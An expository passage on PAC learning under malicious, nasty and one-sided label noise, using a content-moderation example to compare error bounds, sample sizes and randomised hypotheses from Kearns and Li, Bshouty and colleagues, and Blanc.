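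Rejections help because they force the adversary to supply more false approvals. When the learner sees only approvals, nothing contradicts a false one, so the adversary only has to make an unacceptable count look like one of many rare acceptable ones. This takes false approvals amounting to about ε/n of the stream. When the learner also sees rejections, a count that makes up 5 per cent of the unacceptable posts receives about 5 per cent of the rejections, and the adversary has to match them with false approvals. It can still outnumber the rejections of a rare count with few false approvals, but each such count adds correspondingly little to the error.

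This protection is weaker if the adversary can alter honest votes as well as add false ones. Diochnos analyses the same counting method with a single stream of labelled examples and an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Each flip removes an honest vote and adds a false one, so the attacker needs to flip only slightly more than half the votes on a count to reverse its result. When there are so many counts that each is rare, flipping slightly more than a share ε/2 of all the labels can raise the error to ε.

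### Lists of conditions

For a list of conditions chosen from n possible ones (a monomial), the u's are posts that each violate a single condition, and rule j consists of condition j alone. The class is therefore positive n-splittable. It is also negative n-splittable, so the ceiling on the corruption rate when learning from one kind of example is again ε/(n − 1). Valiant's 1985 algorithm, which uses only approvals, tolerates a rate of order ε/n and runs in polynomial time. Even with unlimited computing time, no approval-only learner can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

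Using both kinds of example raises the tolerable corruption rate to at least ε/4 if computing time is unlimited, because Theorem 7 covers every finite class. The known gain for fast learners is much smaller. Rerunning an ordinary learner, as in the previous section, improves on the approval-only rate only by a factor of order ln(n/ε), which is about 7 at n = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

Theorem 18 gives a better rate when the target is a short list of at most s conditions. Its algorithm looks for conditions that together account for nearly all the rejections, as in the set cover problem of the previous section. It may leave a share ε/2 of the rejections unexplained, which allows for false ones. Each condition carries a penalty equal to the share of approvals that violate it, because including the condition would mean rejecting those posts.

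The learner then builds its list greedily, each time adding the condition violated by the smallest share of approvals per newly explained rejection. Kearns and Li prove that the shares for the resulting list add up to at most 2H(m) + 3 times the lowest possible total, where m is the number of rejections and H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or roughly ln m + 0.6. No honest approval violates any of the target's conditions, so the share for each is at most η and the total for all s of them is at most sη. The greedy list's total is therefore also small, so the list wrongly rejects few acceptable posts.

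Suppose there are 10,000 possible conditions, the target uses at most five of them, and ε = 0.1. With the constants from this guarantee and an allowance for errors in estimating the prices, the algorithm tolerates a noise rate of about 0.02 per cent. An algorithm that sees only one kind of example can tolerate at most about 0.001 per cent. Short targets do not raise that limit, because the rules in its proof already have only one condition each. Seeing both kinds of example therefore raises the tolerable noise rate about twentyfold here, though 0.02 per cent is still only one malicious example in 5,000.

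### The advantage under random errors

The limit of ε/(t − 1) in Theorem 2 also holds under random classification noise, provided that the learner knows only an upper bound on the noise rate. In the theorem's proof, the adversary always sends uⱼ as a false approval, and uⱼ is the only unacceptable post that comes up, so a careless labeller who mistakes a random unacceptable post for an acceptable one would also send uⱼ every time. For splittable classes with large t, this limit is much stricter than the limit of ε/(1 + ε) from the first section (Theorem 6), but Theorem 6 also covers classes too simple for Theorem 2 to give a useful limit.

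Random noise has no such ceiling for learners that see both kinds of example, so the difference can be extreme. For example, a k-CNF rule is a list of conditions that each offer up to k alternatives, such as "cites a source or carries an opinion label" for k = 2. Kearns and Li show that an approval-only learner can tolerate a noise rate of at most order ε/nᵏ for these rules. With n = 100 features and k = 2, the 4,950 pairs of features make the class 4,950-splittable, so at ε = 0.1 the ceiling is about 0.002 per cent, for δ below 1/4,950. By contrast, Angluin and Laird give a polynomial-time algorithm that learns k-CNF rules from both kinds of example at any random noise rate below one half.

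Their algorithm tests each condition separately. It takes all the posts that violate the condition, whatever their labels, and calculates what share of them the labeller approved. If the condition belongs to the target, all these posts are unacceptable, so the labeller approved only the share η that it mislabelled. If the condition doesn't belong and a share q of the posts violating it is acceptable, the labeller approved a share η + (1 − 2η)q. For a moderator who errs 30 per cent of the time, the approved share is 30 per cent for a condition in the target and 50 per cent for one outside it when half the posts violating it are acceptable. The learner keeps the conditions whose share is close to η and ignores those that almost no post violates, since they hardly affect the error.

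The calculation shows that, without rejections, a learner can count the approved posts that violate a condition but can't determine what share of all violating posts they are. If there are a few hundred such posts, the labeller may have mistakenly approved posts with a common fault or correctly approved posts with a rare, harmless feature.

### When only one kind of example is corrupted

Kearns and Li assume that the adversary corrupts both sources at the same rate. On a real site the rates may differ widely, for example if approvals come from paid staff and rejections come from user reports that anyone can file. Let a be the share of approvals that the adversary controls, and r the share of rejections.

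The counting argument for symmetric functions extends to this case. The learner wrongly rejects a count only if false rejections outnumber honest approvals, and wrongly accepts one only if false approvals outnumber honest rejections. With enough examples, it therefore wrongly rejects at most a share r/(1 − a) of the acceptable posts and wrongly accepts at most a share a/(1 − r) of the unacceptable ones. If a = 0 and r = 0.2, the adversary can make the learner reject up to 20 per cent of the acceptable posts but can't make it accept any unacceptable ones.

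If the learner knows that the approvals are honest, it can do better by ignoring the rejections. It accepts every count that appears at least once among the approvals, and with enough approvals its error becomes arbitrarily small, even if every rejection is false. More generally, a learner that trusts its approvals can always use the best approval-only method, so hostile rejections can at most remove the benefit that honest rejections would have added.

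That floor disappears if the learner knows that one source is honest but not which one. Take three posts and two rules. Both rules approve v and reject x, but only rule 1 approves u. Now compare two situations in which the adversary controls a share η of one source:

| | Rule 1 is the target, rejections corrupted | Rule 2 is the target, approvals corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of u among approvals | η, all true | η, all false |
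| Share of v among approvals | 1 − η | 1 − η |
| Share of u among rejections | η, all false | η, all true |
| Share of x among rejections | 1 − η | 1 − η |

The learner receives the same examples in both situations. If it rejects u, it wrongly rejects a share η of the acceptable posts in the first situation, and if it accepts u, it wrongly accepts a share η of the unacceptable posts in the second. It therefore can't succeed when η is ε or more, even though one of its sources is uncorrupted. A learner that knew which source was uncorrupted would classify u correctly after seeing it once in that source, so knowing where the corruption is can matter more than the amount of corruption. The limit of ε is exact for symmetric functions, because the counting learner succeeds at any rate below ε without knowing which source is corrupted.

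What approvals alone guarantee also depends on the class. Half-planes fail the condition from Ben-David and colleagues for learning from approvals alone, so the learner's entire guarantee comes from rejections, and hostile rejections can destroy it. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) shows that unlabelled data can restore a guarantee that doesn't depend on rejections. The learner receives approvals and unlabelled items from a reference source, which must include every kind of item that is common in the real data. An archive in which at least half the posts are typical of the site would do, since no kind of post is then more than twice as common on the site as in the archive. With such a source, every class of finite VC dimension d becomes learnable from approvals, and in the simplest case the number needed is of order d/ε². The site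 in the example could therefore still learn despite many false reports if it had honest approvals and an archive that the people filing the reports couldn't alter.

In other cases, a few false approvals are enough to remove the floor. In the example with 100 warning signs, one false approval in 500 is about twice the ceiling for approval-only learners, so the learner needs rejections that are at least partly reliable.

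When computing time is limited, uncorrupted rejections protect a learner less than uncorrupted approvals do. A fast learner of lists of conditions can't simply discard corrupted approvals, because it can't learn from rejections alone, as the first section noted. Combining the two streams is also hard. The set cover evidence in the previous section applies even when only the approvals are corrupted, because the adversary in Kearns and Li's construction leaves every rejection correct.

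Later work on unequal corruption mostly concerns random errors. Diochnos's survey lists several random models in which the two labels have different error rates, but no adversarial model with a separate rate for each. In class-conditional noise, the labeller wrongly rejects acceptable items at one rate and wrongly approves unacceptable items at another. The two rates must add up to less than one, so one of them may exceed one half. For example, a moderator who rejects 60 per cent of acceptable posts and approves 10 per cent of unacceptable ones still approves acceptable posts four times as often. A majority vote would reject both kinds, but a learner that knew the rates could tell them apart by setting its cut-off for the approval rate between 10 and 40 per cent. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) extends the standard proof to unequal rates and notes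 that the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is still a good choice if both rates are below one half.

When errors go in only one direction, one of the two labels is always correct. Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, point out that every class learnable under ordinary random noise is also learnable under this one-sided noise. So are parity rules, the notable exception in the first section's discussion of noise-tolerant classes. Parity rules can be learned from correctly labelled examples of a single kind, so a learner can ignore every example with the unreliable label. Simon, in *PAC-Learning in the Presence of One-sided Classification Noise*, proves that a strategy called Minimum One-sided Disagreement needs a sample size within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The strategy often requires solving an NP-hard problem, but Simon gives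 fast algorithms for simple classes such as unions of intervals.

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives conditions under which a learner that doesn't know the two error rates can still work out what the honest approvals and rejections look like. Essentially, a majority of the observed labels must be correct, and the acceptable and unacceptable items must not be too similar, which is always true if a fixed rule separates them. The learner estimates how much of each contaminated stream is present in the other. This works because random errors put ordinary unacceptable posts among the approvals, and the same posts also appear among the rejections. A malicious adversary can avoid detection by sending false approvals of posts that rarely appear among the rejections.

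## Nasty noise: an adversary sees all the data before choosing what to corrupt

A malicious adversary can send false approvals, but it can't remove the honest rejections that contradict them. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz lifted this restriction in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999; journal version 2002). On the discussion site, their adversary is like someone with access to the database of labelled posts, who reads the whole sample before the program receives it and overwrites the entries most useful for learning.

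### How the adversary corrupts the sample

The learner asks for m examples. The adversary draws m posts independently from the site's usual mix and gives each its correct label. It then reads this clean sample and chooses which examples to corrupt, using its knowledge of the target, the mix of posts and the learning algorithm. It can replace each chosen example with any post and any label. The learner receives the m examples without being told which ones have changed.

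The number of corrupted examples must follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m coin tosses that each land heads with probability η. With 1,000 posts and η = 0.02, this number averages 20 and usually lies between about 11 and 29. Malicious noise has the same distribution, but there the coin tosses also determine which examples the adversary controls. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that under nasty noise only the overall distribution has to be binomial. The adversary may therefore corrupt more examples when the sample contains more that it wants to remove.

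Blanc and colleagues describe a nasty adversary as one that removes about ηm examples and then adds as many of its own, whereas a malicious adversary can, roughly speaking, only add examples. Under malicious noise, the uncorrupted examples are therefore a fair random sample of the site. A nasty adversary leaves their labels correct but chooses which ones remain, so even if a learner could find and discard every corrupted entry, it could still be left with a biased sample.

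Blanc and colleagues also define "strong" malicious noise, in which the adversary sees the entire clean sample but coin tosses still select the examples it may replace. This adversary knows as much as a nasty one, but it can't choose to delete a particular post.

### Adversaries that only change labels

Bshouty and colleagues also defined a weaker model, nasty classification noise. The adversary still reads the sample before choosing which examples to corrupt, but can change only their labels. This is like someone who can edit the moderator's verdicts but not the posts, and so can't change how often each kind of post appears.

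Like the vote-flipping attacker in the previous section, this adversary can use all its flips on one rare kind of post and reverse the majority there. The label-flipping adversary in the section on malicious noise couldn't do this, because chance determined which labels it controlled.

Agnostic noise is closely related to nasty noise. It takes its name from agnostic learning, where the designer doesn't assume that any candidate rule fits the labels perfectly. In the version Blanc uses, the adversary commits in advance to a corrupted way of labelling posts that differs from the target on at most a share η of them and may involve random choices. The learner then receives ordinary random posts with these labels. Any learner that withstands nasty classification noise also withstands agnostic noise at the same rate, because an adversary that sees the sample can imitate one that doesn't.

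The converse nearly holds. Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that a learner can remove the adversary's advantage from seeing the data by requesting a larger sample and using only a random part of it. The adversary doesn't know which part the learner will use, so it can't tailor its changes to those examples. If the original learner needs n examples and the adversary changes only labels, a sample of order n⁴ is enough for any fixed precision.

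An adversary that reads the sample before corrupting it can still force a learner to use more data. Suppose a site has an unknown number M of different posts, all equally common. A learner can estimate M from roughly √M draws by counting how often posts repeat. An adversary that reads the sample and may delete entries can remove the few repeats, and Blanc and Valiant prove that the estimate then takes roughly M draws. They conclude that, apart from such increases in sample size, keeping the data secret from the adversary adds little robustness.

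Agnostic learning and noise models often measure error differently, which can make their guarantees look inconsistent. Diochnos uses "risk" for a hypothesis's error against honest labels and "disagreement rate" for its error against labels that may be corrupt. A hypothesis that minimises disagreements has an error of about η when the aim is to predict the corrupted labels, but its error can be 2η when the aim is to recover the target.

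### Why a fixed hypothesis cannot beat an error of 2η

Bshouty and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee an error below 2η under nasty noise if the class of rules includes two that agree on one post and differ on another. The result applies to hypotheses that give each post one fixed verdict.

Suppose again that the site receives only a standard post and one piece of medical advice, and that the medical advice makes up a share 2η of the traffic. Both rules approve the standard post. Rule 1 approves the medical advice and rule 2 rejects it. The adversary leaves every standard post alone. For each copy of the medical advice it tosses a fair coin, and on heads it flips the label. Each example then has a chance of 2η × ½ = η of being corrupted, so the number of corruptions is binomial, as the model requires. The learner receives the following mixture:

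| Example received | Rule 1 is the target | Rule 2 is the target | Both, at η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard post, approved | 1 − 2η | 1 − 2η | 90% |
| Medical advice, approved | η, all true | η, all false | 5% |
| Medical advice, rejected | η, all false | η, all true | 5% |

The two targets produce identical samples, however large m is. The hypothesis must either accept or reject the medical advice, and for at least one of the targets that choice is wrong with probability at least one half. A wrong choice gives an error of 2η, so no learner can guarantee an error below 2η with a failure probability below one half.

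The adversary in this proof only flips labels, and it could have decided how to flip them before seeing any data, so the same bound holds for nasty classification noise and agnostic noise. A hypothesis that labelled the medical advice by coin toss would have an error of only η under either rule. The next section covers what such hypotheses can achieve.

When η is 5 per cent, the best error for a fixed hypothesis is 10 per cent under nasty noise but only about 5.3 per cent under malicious noise. The error is higher under nasty noise because each flip also removes a true label, as in the vote-flipping attack.

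*Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise* (Zhao, 2025) applies the same proof to comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z", which approve y and reject z relative to x. One frequently repeated comparison replaces the medical advice, and the adversary reverses half of its copies. The bound is still 2η.

### The guarantee from minimising disagreements

A learner can get its error as close to 2η as it likes by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Bshouty and colleagues showed that a polynomial number of examples is enough for any class of finite VC dimension. Zhao writes out an argument for comparisons that also works for single posts.

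Suppose the adversary has changed 5 per cent of the sample. The target disagrees with the corrupted sample only on changed examples, so on at most 5 per cent of it. The learner's rule has no more disagreements than the target. In the worst case, the rule agrees with every changed example and disagrees with another 5 per cent that were unchanged, so it is wrong on 10 per cent of the original clean sample. Because that sample was drawn at random from the site, the rule's true error is also close to 10 per cent.

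The sample must be large enough that the number of changes is unlikely to far exceed its average and the clean sample is unlikely to misrepresent the site. For a million candidate rules, η = 5 per cent and δ = 0.01, standard probability bounds give a sample of about 106,000 posts for an error of at most 12 per cent, and about 424,000 for at most 11 per cent. Zhao shows that, in general, a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/Δ² suffices, where d is the VC dimension and Δ is the margin by which the error may exceed 2η.

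Any learner needs at least on the order of η/Δ² + d/Δ examples. The first term arises in the same way as its counterpart near the ceiling for malicious noise, except that Δ is now the gap between the shares of correct and false labels on the disputed post. Ignoring constants, this term comes to about 500 examples when η is 5 per cent and Δ is 1 per cent, and 50,000 when Δ falls to 0.1 per cent. The second term comes from rare posts that a small sample is likely to miss.

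For comparisons, d depends on what the designer assumes about distance. With N items and no restriction on the distances, d is of order N², or roughly a million for 1,000 items. If the items are points in a ten-dimensional space with ordinary distances, d is of order 10N, or roughly 10,000 for the same 1,000 items.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take far too long, as it can under malicious noise. Bshouty and colleagues also give efficient learners for what they call "a fairly wide family of concept classes", and later researchers added others for particular kinds of data. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) gave the first polynomial-time learners whose error under nasty noise doesn't grow with the number of features, both for intersections of a fixed number of halfspaces and for rules that compare a low-degree polynomial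 with a threshold. These learners require well-behaved data, such as Gaussian data. *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models* (2024) achieves an error within a small term of 2η for rules that a logic circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute. One η in its bound is the share of clean examples that the adversary removed.

### Erasing every rejection

Suppose that 3 per cent of the site's posts are unacceptable and η is 5 per cent. A sample of 10,000 posts then contains about 300 rejections, and the adversary may corrupt about 500 posts, so it can always corrupt every rejection. To keep the number of corruptions binomial, it selects all the rejections and a random 2.06 per cent of the approvals, which gives each post a 5 per cent chance of selection overall. It can leave the selected approvals unchanged.

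The adversary can erase the rejections by replacing them with ordinary acceptable posts. Every label is then true, but the learner receives only approvals. A learner designed for approvals would still find a good rule if the class can be learned from approvals alone, but half-planes cannot be learned that way.

The adversary can do more damage by keeping the unacceptable posts and marking them as approved. The sample then looks exactly like one from a site whose moderator accepts everything. Relying on approvals doesn't protect a learner, because 3 per cent of them are now false, and the false ones cover every kind of post that the moderator rejects.

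A malicious adversary at the same noise rate has only a 5 per cent chance of controlling each rejection, so about 285 of the 300 remain. It can send up to about 500 false approvals of the same posts, enough to outnumber the remaining rejections, but the learner can still see that the labels conflict.

Blanc and colleagues build a class of rules around a similar difference. Part of each rule spells out a codeword, a string of bits in which 1s are rare. The nasty adversary changes every 1 to a 0, so the learner receives a string of 0s whichever codeword is correct. The malicious adversary can only place a false 0 beside a true 1, so the learner sees both values and knows that the bit is unreliable. The code lets the learner use the remaining bits to narrow the possible codewords to a short list, and other examples identify the right one.

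Held-out data from the same sample doesn't reveal the erasure, because the adversary has edited it too. A program that accepts everything would get a perfect score on the held-out data. A standard safeguard is to train several hypotheses on separate parts of the data and keep the one that does best on another part. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary sees all the parts together and can coordinate its changes across them.

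### Overall error and error on rejected items

The program that accepts everything is wrong about 3 per cent of posts, which is within the 10 per cent that the 2η bound allows. The guarantee therefore holds even though the learner has learned nothing about what to reject. A program that had seen no data could also satisfy it.

A program with an overall error of E can have an error as high as E/p on the unacceptable posts, where p is their share of the traffic. If η is 5 per cent and p is 3 per cent, 2η/p is more than 100 per cent, so the overall guarantee does not limit how many unacceptable posts the program lets through. For the guarantee to cap the error on these posts at 10 per cent, η could be at most 0.15 per cent, or about one example in 667.

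Measuring wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, as Kearns and Li do, reveals the failure immediately but doesn't give the learner a way to avoid it. Suppose the site's posts divide equally among 33 topics, about 3 per cent each, and the moderator objects to one topic or to none. If the adversary changes every rejection to an approval, the sample looks the same whichever topic, if any, the moderator objects to. A learner that may wrongly reject up to 10 per cent of the acceptable posts can reject three topics at random, but these will include the forbidden topic only 1 time in 11 on average.

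Under malicious noise at the same rate of 5 per cent, this learner can do well by rejecting every topic that has at least 200 rejections, however many approvals it also has. In a sample of 10,000, about 288 honest rejections of the forbidden topic remain, enough to pass this threshold. The adversary controls about 500 examples, so it can very probably push no more than two acceptable topics over the threshold. The learner then rejects all the unacceptable posts and wrongly rejects at most 2/32, or 6.25 per cent, of the acceptable ones.

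A nasty adversary can also leave the learner with rejections that are all false. Hiding the forbidden topic takes about 303 changes. The adversary can use the remaining 197 or so to mark most of the 303 posts on some acceptable topic as rejected. A learner that minimises disagreements will then reject the acceptable topic and accept the forbidden one. Its overall error is 6.1 per cent, still within the guarantee.

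To protect the rejections, the site has to measure the two errors separately and limit how many rejections the adversary can corrupt. Suppose it collects approvals and rejections as two samples, and the adversary can change only 5 per cent of each. The argument for minimising disagreements then applies to each sample separately. The learner picks a rule that disagrees with little more than 5 per cent of either sample, and the rule's error is at most slightly over 10 per cent on the acceptable posts and on the unacceptable ones.

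Collecting more rejections also helps when the adversary can alter any entry. Suppose the site gathers 5,000 approvals and 5,000 rejections instead of 9,700 and 300, and an intruder can alter any 500 entries. Even if the intruder alters only rejections, this corrupts just 10 per cent of them. If the samples are large enough for the class of rules, a rule that disagrees with at most 10 per cent of each sample then has an error of at most about 20 per cent on either kind of post.

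## The lowest error and the computing time possible against each adversary

When a nasty adversary leaves equal numbers of approvals and rejections of the same medical advice post, a program that tosses a coin each time the post comes up has half the worst-case error of one that always gives the same verdict. Such a program uses a randomised hypothesis, which gives each post a probability of approval. Its error is an average over the posts and the coin tosses. Blanc determined the lowest error that randomised hypotheses can guarantee against each of the adversaries described so far.

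### Why probabilities can beat fixed verdicts

The older lower bounds rely on an adversary that makes two targets produce the same data. The labels on the disputed post are then random, so Blanc sees little reason to require a deterministic hypothesis. Similarly, when the evidence for and against rain is evenly balanced, a forecast of a 50 per cent chance is more useful than a firm yes or no.

The coin toss lowers the worst-case error because the adversary can no longer make the program wrong every time, though it gives the site no new information about the medical advice. A probability near one half also indicates a post with conflicting labels, which a moderator can then check.

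Fixed verdicts do worse than randomised ones only when individual posts recur often. If no single post makes up a noticeable share of the traffic, the learner can toss a coin once for each post in advance and keep the result. Over many different posts the good and bad tosses balance out, so the fixed hypothesis has nearly the same error as the randomised one.

Under malicious noise, the adversary can split the labels evenly on a post that makes up a share η/(1 − η) of the honest traffic, or 5.26 per cent at η = 5 per cent. Predicting that post's label by coin toss halves the resulting error to 2.63 per cent. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee a lower error. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* expresses the same limit as a ceiling on the noise rate, which rises from ε/(1 + ε) for a fixed hypothesis to 2ε/(1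 + 2ε) for a randomised one. For an allowed error of 10 per cent, the ceiling rises from 9.1 to 16.7 per cent. The required sample size grows steeply near the lower ceiling only for fixed hypotheses. A learner with a randomised hypothesis can go slightly past that ceiling with about d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension.

In 1999, however, the researchers could approach the new limit only with a sample larger than the number of possible posts, which let the learner memorise each post's labels. With a sample proportional to d, they reached 6/7 of the fixed error, or 4.51 per cent at η = 5 per cent, but their method required solving a hard combinatorial problem. They asked whether a learner could reach the limit with a reasonable sample, and Blanc showed that it can. The table compares Blanc's results with the older ones for fixed hypotheses. With enough examples, a learner can get arbitrarily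 close to each figure.

| Adversary | Lowest error, fixed | Lowest error, randomised | Fixed, η = 5% | Randomised, η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 5.26% | 2.63% |
| Nasty noise, any mix of posts | 2η | 3η/2 | 10% | 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, known mix of posts | 2η | η | 10% | 5% |
| Label flips only | 2η | η | 10% | 5% |

The last row covers nasty classification noise and agnostic noise, and its proof is the shortest. The learner looks for a hypothesis that agrees with every candidate rule at least as often as the labels do. The labels agree with the target on about 95 per cent of the posts, so the hypothesis agrees with it at least that often. Blanc points out that this condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, which algorithmic fairness researchers use to check that predictions are not biased against any group on a list. Copying the labels would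 satisfy the condition on the sample but would not predict labels for new posts, so Blanc's learner builds its hypothesis from majority votes among candidate rules.

No single learner can achieve the best error against both malicious noise and label flips. Suppose medical advice makes up 15 per cent of a sample, with 10 points approved and 5 rejected. The approvals could be honest and the rejections added by a malicious adversary with η = 5 per cent. The hypothesis would then have to approve medical advice at least 75 per cent of the time to stay within the limit for malicious noise. Alternatively, all 15 points could have been honest rejections, two thirds of which were flipped by an adversary with η = 10 per cent. The hypothesis would then have to approve medical advice at most 67 per cent of the time to stay within the limit for label flips. No hypothesis can do both, so the designer has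 to decide which adversary to guard against. The learner for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise, because its error under label flips is at most about 3η/2.

### How the learner for malicious noise works

Blanc's proof starts with a loss that compares a hypothesis with one candidate rule. For each example in the sample, let p be the probability that the hypothesis contradicts the label. Up to a constant factor, the loss adds p for every example whose label the candidate agrees with and subtracts one half for every example whose label the candidate disagrees with. The learner looks for a hypothesis whose loss is zero or less against every candidate.

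Such a hypothesis has a low error because the target is one of the candidates. In a sample of 10,000 with 5 per cent malicious examples, the target disagrees with at most about 500 labels, so the subtractions come to at most 250, and so do the values of p on the other examples. Those other examples include all 9,500 or so honest ones, so the hypothesis contradicts an honest label with an average probability of at most 250/9,500, or 2.63 per cent. The learner doesn't need to know which examples are honest, or even what the noise rate is.

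The remaining step is to show that a single hypothesis can satisfy this condition for every candidate. The loss is linear in the hypothesis's probabilities, so we can apply the minimax lemma for two-player games, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Here the learner picks a hypothesis to make the loss small, and an opponent picks a candidate rule to make it large. By the lemma, the order in which they move makes no difference when both may randomise, so it is enough to show that the learner can respond well once it knows how the opponent will choose among the candidates.

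This version is much easier, because the learner can treat each post separately. If the opponent chooses a rule that approves a certain post with probability 60 per cent, the learner can keep its average loss on that post to at most zero, whatever the post's label, with a hypothesis that approves it with a probability between 67 and 75 per cent. Neither copying the opponent's 60 per cent nor always following the majority guarantees this.

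A majority vote among a few rules gives a response between these extremes. If the learner draws seven rules the same way as the opponent and follows their majority, it approves the post 71 per cent of the time. The requirement is tightest when the opponent is nearly evenly split, where the hypothesis has to double the opponent's lean towards one verdict. A majority of five multiplies a small lean by only 1.875, and a majority of seven by about 2.19. Blanc's hypothesis uses seven rules with probability 16/19 and a single rule otherwise, which makes the factor exactly 2.

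Small majorities also need fewer examples, because the VC dimension of majorities of seven rules is at most a constant multiple of d. About d/Δ² examples therefore bring the error within Δ of the limit. To find the hypothesis, the learner starts with any rule, searches for the candidate with the largest loss against its current hypothesis, mixes that candidate in, and repeats. About 1/Δ rounds are enough. Blanc first had a more complicated proof of this and simplified it after ChatGPT-5 suggested a connection to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method.

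The majorities are necessary because a random choice among the original rules can leave the error well above the limit. Suppose there are 20 posts and each candidate rule approves exactly one of them. At η = 5 per cent, a malicious adversary can present a sample in which all 20 posts appear equally often and every label is a rejection. The one acceptable post never comes up on the real site, so every example of it in the sample is a false rejection supplied by the adversary. Rejecting everything would then give no errors, but each rule has to approve one post. Any random choice among the rules has an error of at least 5 per cent for at least one possible target, which is almost twice the limit. A majority of several different rules can reject every post.

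### Nasty noise and the value of trusted unlabelled posts

The same learner guarantees an error of at most about 3η/2 under nasty noise. If η is 5 per cent, about 9,500 of the 10,000 original clean examples survive, and the hypothesis mislabels at most about 250 of them on average. It may also mislabel all 500 examples that the adversary removed, which brings the total to at most about 750 errors, or 7.5 per cent.

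Before Blanc's work, researchers knew only that the lowest error for randomised hypotheses lay between η and 2η. Blanc's lower bound shows how an adversary can force 3η/2. Suppose that about a thousand ordinary posts share 90 per cent of the honest traffic equally. One news story makes up another 5 per cent, and the medical advice makes up the last 5 per cent. The candidate rules can label these posts in any combination. The adversary corrupts every copy of the news story:

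- It turns nearly all of them into copies of the medical advice with the wrong label, so the medical advice makes up about 10 per cent of the sample and its labels are evenly split.
- It leaves a few copies of the news story but gives them the wrong label, so the story looks like one more ordinary post that makes up 0.09 per cent of the sample.

The learner sees about a thousand rare posts, each with consistent labels, and can't tell which posts have false labels. Its best strategy is to believe all the labels, which gives an error of 5 per cent, and to guess at random on the medical advice, which adds another 2.5 per cent.

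A learner given the normal mix of posts could detect that the news story had almost disappeared. It could then toss a coin for the news story too, which would reduce its error to 5 per cent. Blanc's learner for a known mix applies this idea systematically. For each candidate rule, it estimates how many examples the adversary must have changed if that rule were the target. It counts the examples that contradict the rule or belong to a chosen group of posts, then subtracts the number that the group would normally contribute. In the example, suppose the group is all posts except the news story, which normally make up 95 per cent of the traffic. Every example in the sample either belongs to this group or contradicts the true rule, so the adversary must have changed at least 5 per cent of the sample.

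For each candidate, the learner uses the group that gives the highest estimate. The minimax lemma again shows that there is a hypothesis whose error against every candidate is at most the estimate for that candidate, plus a small margin. The estimate for the target cannot be much more than η, because the adversary made no more changes than that.

The learner doesn't need a full description of the mix, only a random sample of unlabelled posts that the adversary hasn't edited. The site might use its server logs, which record what people posted but not how moderators judged it. The learner needs on the order of d/Δ⁴ unlabelled posts, compared with d/Δ² labelled ones. With d = 50 and Δ = 1 per cent, that is 5 billion unlabelled and 500,000 labelled posts, leaving out constants and logarithms.

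Computing time is the main open problem for this learner. Blanc's other learners are fast if they have a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements, although the subroutine itself can take far too long. For nasty noise with a known mix, Blanc has no fast method even with such a subroutine, and calls finding one "an enticing open problem".

### Fast learners that must cope with any mix of posts

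With unlimited computing time, a learner that minimises disagreements has an error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise. The two kinds of noise could differ more for learners that run in polynomial time. Two general methods had proofs only for malicious noise: Kearns and Li's method of rerunning an ordinary learner, and a form of boosting, which combines many weak hypotheses into an accurate one.

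Blanc and colleagues proved that both methods can be adapted to nasty noise, because malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent for learners that must work with any mix of posts. If a polynomial-time learner has error ε under malicious noise at rate η, then some polynomial-time learner has error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate.

The proof treats nasty noise as removing honest examples and then adding false ones. Removing a share η of the honest examples has the same effect as changing the mix of posts on the site, and the learner can handle any mix. A malicious adversary could also add false examples to the altered mix, so the learner's error on that mix is at most ε. The altered mix makes up a share 1 − η of the real one, and the learner may be wrong about everything in the rest. At η = 5 per cent, this raises the fixed limit from 5.26 to 10 per cent and the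 randomised limit from 2.63 to 7.5 per cent. Both results match the table, so no general conversion can add less error.

This argument applies to an adversary that chooses its changes before the sample is drawn. To handle one that reads the sample first, the learner draws a much larger sample and uses a random part of it, as Blanc and Valiant proposed. If the original learner needs 1,000 examples, the larger sample is on the order of 1,000⁴, or a trillion, ignoring other factors. The conversion runs in polynomial time but is far from practical.

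### Why held-out tests fail, and what replaces them

The conversion also has to keep the risk of failure low. The usual way to do this is to train hypotheses on separate groups of examples and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. Under nasty noise, this can be worthless even if every label is correct.

Blanc and colleagues demonstrate this with a learner that outputs a perfect hypothesis about nine times in ten. The rest of the time, it searches its data for a special post that lists other posts, and outputs a hypothesis that is right about the listed posts and wrong about all others on the site. Such lists never occur in honest traffic. A nasty adversary reads the whole sample, including the held-out part, and replaces the examples it may corrupt with copies of one list that names every post in the sample. If the groups are reasonably large, nearly all of them receive a copy.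 The bad hypotheses then get a perfect score on the held-out examples. If the site has a hundred times as many posts as the sample, these hypotheses are wrong about at least 99 per cent of them. Because the good and bad hypotheses tie, the learner picks a bad one about one time in ten, however many it has trained.

Leaving out the test fixes the problem. The learner shuffles the sample, splits it into k groups and trains a hypothesis on each. It then classifies each new post with one of the k hypotheses, picked at random each time, so the final error is the average of the k errors.

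The adversary can still coordinate its changes across the groups, so the k errors are not independent, but after the shuffle the numbers of corrupted examples in the groups are independent. Blanc and colleagues prove that an adversary with even a small chance of pushing the average error well above ε could also push the expected error on a single group above ε, which the original learner's guarantee rules out. With k = 9,600 groups, there is a 99 per cent chance that the average exceeds the expected error by no more than 5 percentage points.

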